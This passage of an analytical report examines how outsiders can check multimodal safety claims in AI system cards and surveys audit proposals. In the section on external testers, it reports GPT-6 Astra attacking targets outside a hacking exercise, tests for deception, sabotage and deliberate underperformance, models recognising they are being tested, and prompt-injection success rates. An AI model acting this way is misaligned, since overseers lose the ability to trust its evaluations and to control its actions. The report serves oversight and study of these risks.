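Public test sets use different measures. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) notes that some report accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, while others use an AI grader to report refusals or safe responses. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) takes a better approach by separating safety failures from failures to recognise the image. It reports both the share of unsafe responses and the share that are safe and useful, so a model that misreads every picture could not get a good result.

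**Safeguards around the model.** Ford and colleagues used the developers' APIs, and the January report excluded platform-specific safeguards. Consumer apps may block requests that succeed through an API. Some APIs also have filters, and outside researchers often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without system-level safeguards, so API results are more comparable to its cards than tests of ChatGPT would be.

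### Matching outside results to the cards

The table compares results for the same named model, although the exact version or reasoning setting may differ.

| Model and input | Developer's result | Outside result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, speech | Avoided unsafe responses in 93% of cases | Wang and colleagues: refused more than 91% | Broadly |
| GPT-5, images | 96.8% to 100% safe, by category | Ford and colleagues: 18.6% of English attacks succeeded | Cannot tell; prompts and scoring differ |
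| GPT-5.2, images | Self-harm: 94.1%, later 98.6%; illicit content and attack planning: 100% | January safety report: 92.1% safe on ordinary prompts | Broadly, except on memes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | Violations rose by 3.1 points, on the likeliest reading | January safety report: 82.5% safe on ordinary prompts | Cannot tell; one is a change, the other a level |
| Gemini 3 Pro, speech | No audio row in the safety table | Wang and colleagues: refused 92.1% in clear English speech | No developer result to compare |
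| Claude Sonnet 4.5, images | Unconfirmed | Ford and colleagues: 10.9% of English attacks succeeded | No confirmed match |

Independent tests best support a system card's findings on speech. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech, and Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern in other models. They could not fully check it for GPT-4o because the audio version they used did not accept text. Their results also show the limits of OpenAI's conclusion, since a test with harmful words can't measure whether a model notices a child's voice. The study did not include GPT-Live.

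Much of the gap between GPT-5's card and the results from Ford and colleagues could come from differences in the tests. OpenAI used requests that it does not describe as adversarial, while Ford and colleagues used deliberate attacks and a very low threshold for harm. Ford's team published its ratings, so other researchers could recalculate the attack success rate, counting only responses rated at least moderately harmful. If the rate stayed near 18.6%, that would be much stronger evidence that the card gave too favourable an impression of the model's resistance to attackers.

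Researchers could run Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same image prompts used to test Gemini 3 Pro. That would show whether the apparent regression in Google's card also appears in an outside test, and how large it is compared with the total number of failures.

Comparing independent tests with the cards would be easier if developers also published results on public test sets. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, reports failure rates of 38.0% and 28.5% for two versions of the open model Apertus on MM-SafetyBench, one of the attack sets in the January report. GPT-5.2 failed about 5.2% of the time on that set, though the graders may have differed. Developers would still need private tests to avoid contamination, but anyone could rerun the public tests and check the published scores.

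## What can an outside reviewer verify?

Without the developer's help, an outside reviewer can verify only the simplest claims in a system card. They can see whether the card reports a test of images or audio, and they can try the public model if they have an account. They would need the test set and the grader to check a score, and the company's internal records to check how red-teamers worked.

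### Four levels of access

| Access needed | Question it can answer | A real claim about images or audio |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Does the developer report a test of this input? | Gemini 3.8 Flash is as safe with images as Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| The public model | Does the model refuse? | GPT-Live follows OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default |
| The test set and grader | Is the score right? | GPT-6 Astra's regression on hateful image requests is not statistically significant |
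| Company records and staff | Did the testing happen as described? | GPT-Live's red-teamers worked with the system-level safeguards off |

A reader can quickly see that the safety table in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash has a row for images but none for audio or video. The company may have run other tests that it didn't report.

A reviewer could check the GPT-Live claim by asking the voice model to copy the reviewer's voice. A successful imitation would count against the claim, but a refusal would be weaker evidence for it, because the public product has safeguards that OpenAI switched off for its red-teamers.

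A model may also behave differently for a reviewer than for other users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. A reviewer who uploads hundreds of pictures of weapons to test the model might be flagged, and Astra would then seem safer to them than it does to most users.

Reviewers also need a lot of responses. OpenAI's score for GPT-Live-1 on real users' requests about illicit behaviour is 0.97. Measuring a rate near 0.97 to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about

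*n* = 1.96² × 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 1,118

spoken requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limits on how often people can use a commercial product may prevent testers from collecting enough data.

To check the claim about Astra and hate, a reviewer would need the image prompts, the model's responses, the grader's instructions and the number of cases. OpenAI's card contains none of these. By contrast, HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, is public, and OpenAI also publishes the formula it uses to adjust scores for answer length. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original test. An outsider could have noticed a discrepancy by rerunning HealthBench, but nobody outside OpenAI could find a similar mistake in the image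 scores that way.

Claims about red-teaming are the hardest to check. A reviewer would need configuration logs or interviews with the testers to confirm that GPT-Live's safeguards were off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that its specialist red-teamers belong to Google's Trust & Safety organization, a detail an auditor could look up. The cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash still describe the teams as separate from model development but no longer name the organization. Outsiders cannot tell whether different people did the work or an editor shortened the sentence.

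### Following references from card to card

A reader has to open six cards to learn how Google DeepMind evaluated the content safety of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first five are, in order, the cards for 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). The sixth, the Gemini 3 Pro card from November 2025, describes the evaluation approach and lists the safety policies.

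| Card | Date | Where it sends readers for the approach | Change in unsafe responses to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | 0.0 points from 3.7 Flash |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | None from 3.6 Flash |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | 0% from 3.5 Flash |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3 Flash | 0% from 3 Flash |
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3 Pro | −2.3% from 2.5 Flash |
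| 3 Pro | November 2025 | Describes it directly | +3.1% from 2.5 Pro |

At the end of the chain, Google DeepMind lists automated tests, human red-teaming and other kinds of evaluation for Gemini 3 Pro, but does not say which of them used images, audio or video. The list also describes work done ten months earlier on a different model.

Google DeepMind reserves the right to update its cards, so an edit to the oldest one could change the stated approach for five later models. Repeating the paragraph that describes the approach in each card, with a list of the inputs tested, would avoid this problem, although references save repetition and show that the developer considers the approach unchanged.

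A reviewer who reads the whole chain can see that the image result was zero in four consecutive cards. Over the same four cards, the change in unsafe text responses ranged from −3.9 to +1.17 points, and the multilingual result ranged from −5.45 to +5.4. The image test may therefore be too easy or too small to register much change.

### Changes after publication

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra begins with a dated change log, the best confirmed example among these developers. It has six entries: two from 9 September 2026, three from 22 September and one from 29 September. OpenAI explains several of the changes. For instance, it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded because it thought the chart was confusing. It also repeats some of the notices in the sections they affect.

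None of the log's six entries concerns the image test. If the log is complete, somebody who cited the image results on the day of publication could still rely on them at the end of September. The log does not give the old HealthBench scores, so a reader needs a saved copy of the original card to judge the size of that correction.

Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives only the date of the latest update. The card for Gemini Omni Flash came out in May 2026, and the list shows an update on 27 August without explaining what changed. Readers of the list cannot tell whether Google DeepMind added or removed a safety result.

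### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in spring 2025 before publishing a card for it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 9 April 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

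Google published the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and Google promised a fuller technical report once the final version was available. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), a version of the card updated on 9 May, describes the same policy of one detailed report for each model family.

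During those three weeks, a reviewer could show the model a photograph and see whether it refused, but had no published result to compare with the response. Gemini 4 Neon's newer card may also have been delayed, since it was missing from Google's list five days after the model's release.

### What the external testers examined

A well-known tester's name can make a whole card seem more reliable, but it supports only the claims that the tester examined. In the 2026 cards, most of the confirmed external work concerns how models behave as agents, with no mention of pictures or speech:

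| Tester and model | Subject | Non-text inputs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on outside software suppliers; sabotage of safety research | None described |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 | Alignment; how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning | Unconfirmed |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Strategic deception and sabotage | None described |
| Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 | Deliberate underperformance in tests | Unconfirmed |
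| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | Hidden instructions in coding, tool use and computer use | Probably screenshots; no separate result |
| Names unconfirmed, Gemini 4 Argon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Unconfirmed |

UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. These results are valuable evidence about an agent exceeding its instructions, but not about whether Astra recognises hateful images.

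Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. It used six test environments and could read the model's reasoning for two of those days. Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from the low rates of misbehaviour, because it had little time and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also gave outside reviewers little time in 2025, when Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

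Gray Swan came closest to testing image inputs, because its attacks covered computer use. With safeguards on, 8.5% of attacks on Astra succeeded at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not report computer use results separately, so the share of successful attacks that came through images is unknown.

This outside result is also less favourable than OpenAI's internal one. In the company's own test of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If every attempt had that chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

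1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%

The two results are compatible because the tests used different attacks. But a reader who saw only the internal score would probably overestimate the model's safety.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on independent external testing for three kinds of risk. Testing with speech would matter most for harmful manipulation, but the inputs used in that testing are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested non-text inputs for any 2026 card.

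### Scores for transparency

Transparency indexes measure whether developers disclose information, so a high score doesn't mean the information is correct. For their *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 in total to assess the public documentation of 50 models. Software searched for the documents, and three AI graders then labelled the information on each subject as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote.

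The Atlas gives 25 of its 100 points to safety evaluation and another 20 to critical risks, such as weapons and child safety. Within those sections, jailbreak tests and disallowed content are worth four points each. Red-teaming results are worth one point, half as much as disclosing how many tokens a model can handle. The 50 models lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety.

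No item covers tests of each input type separately, so xAI and Microsoft could score about 80% without a confirmed safety score for image requests on their recent models. It would be easy to add an item for the share of a model's accepted input types that have a safety result in its system card. Gemini 3.8 Flash would score two out of four because its card reports results for text and images.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores developers item by item. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which contains the December 2025 results, gives Google 0 for disclosing its five largest public sources of training data. Google argued that disclosing them could create security weaknesses and help people tamper with the data. It is unconfirmed how the index scored Google's safety evaluations, or whether any item covers tests of particular inputs.

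Even a perfect index of this kind would help only at the first level of access. OpenAI could get credit on it for publishing an image score, but a reviewer couldn't use it to check whether the score was right.

### Proposals for audits and deeper access

Two proposals from January 2026 would give outsiders the access they need for the harder checks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine confidential safety information and publish their conclusions. They argue that publishing more is not enough, because some safety information should stay confidential and much of it needs expert interpretation.

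*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. At level 2, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. The paper recommends that the leading companies reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

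The private information could include governance records and interviews with staff, which a reviewer would need to check the GPT-Live red-teaming claim. The proposal also covers harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, so an audit could examine how a voice model treats lonely users. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, so a finding about a voice model's refusals would lapse after a major update.

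Charnock and colleagues concentrate on dangerous-capability evaluations, and separate three things that testers need: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the responses | Minimal |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible responses | Substantial |
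| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings, and permission to retrain it | Comprehensive |

Response probabilities help testers find rare failures. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer to a spoken request once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who plays the recording 100 times has about a 90% chance of never hearing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to occur. At AL3, testers could also run the pixel-level attacks that are otherwise practical mainly on models with downloadable weights.

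Security is the most serious objection to AL3. Testers might leak trade secrets or carry knowledge from one developer to another. A malicious tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and controlled interfaces that let testers run an analysis without copying the model. Some of the technology for private analysis is still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at this scale.

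The security objection applies much less to checking the image scores. An auditor would need the prompts, the responses and the grader's instructions, which they could read on the developer's premises, but not the model's weights.

Outside review would also cost developers money, because they would need staff to arrange access and supervise testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a single contact person at each company. A full audit of a company would still be expensive, but checking one score need not be. If an auditor read 300 randomly chosen responses that the grader had passed and found none unsafe, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all passed responses were unsafe. Reading the 300 responses would take ten hours at two minutes each.

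It is hard for auditors to stay independent when developers choose and pay them, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They consider it urgent to find new ways of paying for audits, but do not settle on one in their main recommendations.

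Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, including Apollo Research and METR, and such organizations could gain from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to have people without a stake in the auditing business set the standards, though it doesn't make the paper's argument wrong. The standards should also require auditors to state which types of input they tested, because an auditor could otherwise approve a multimodal model after examining only its responses to text.
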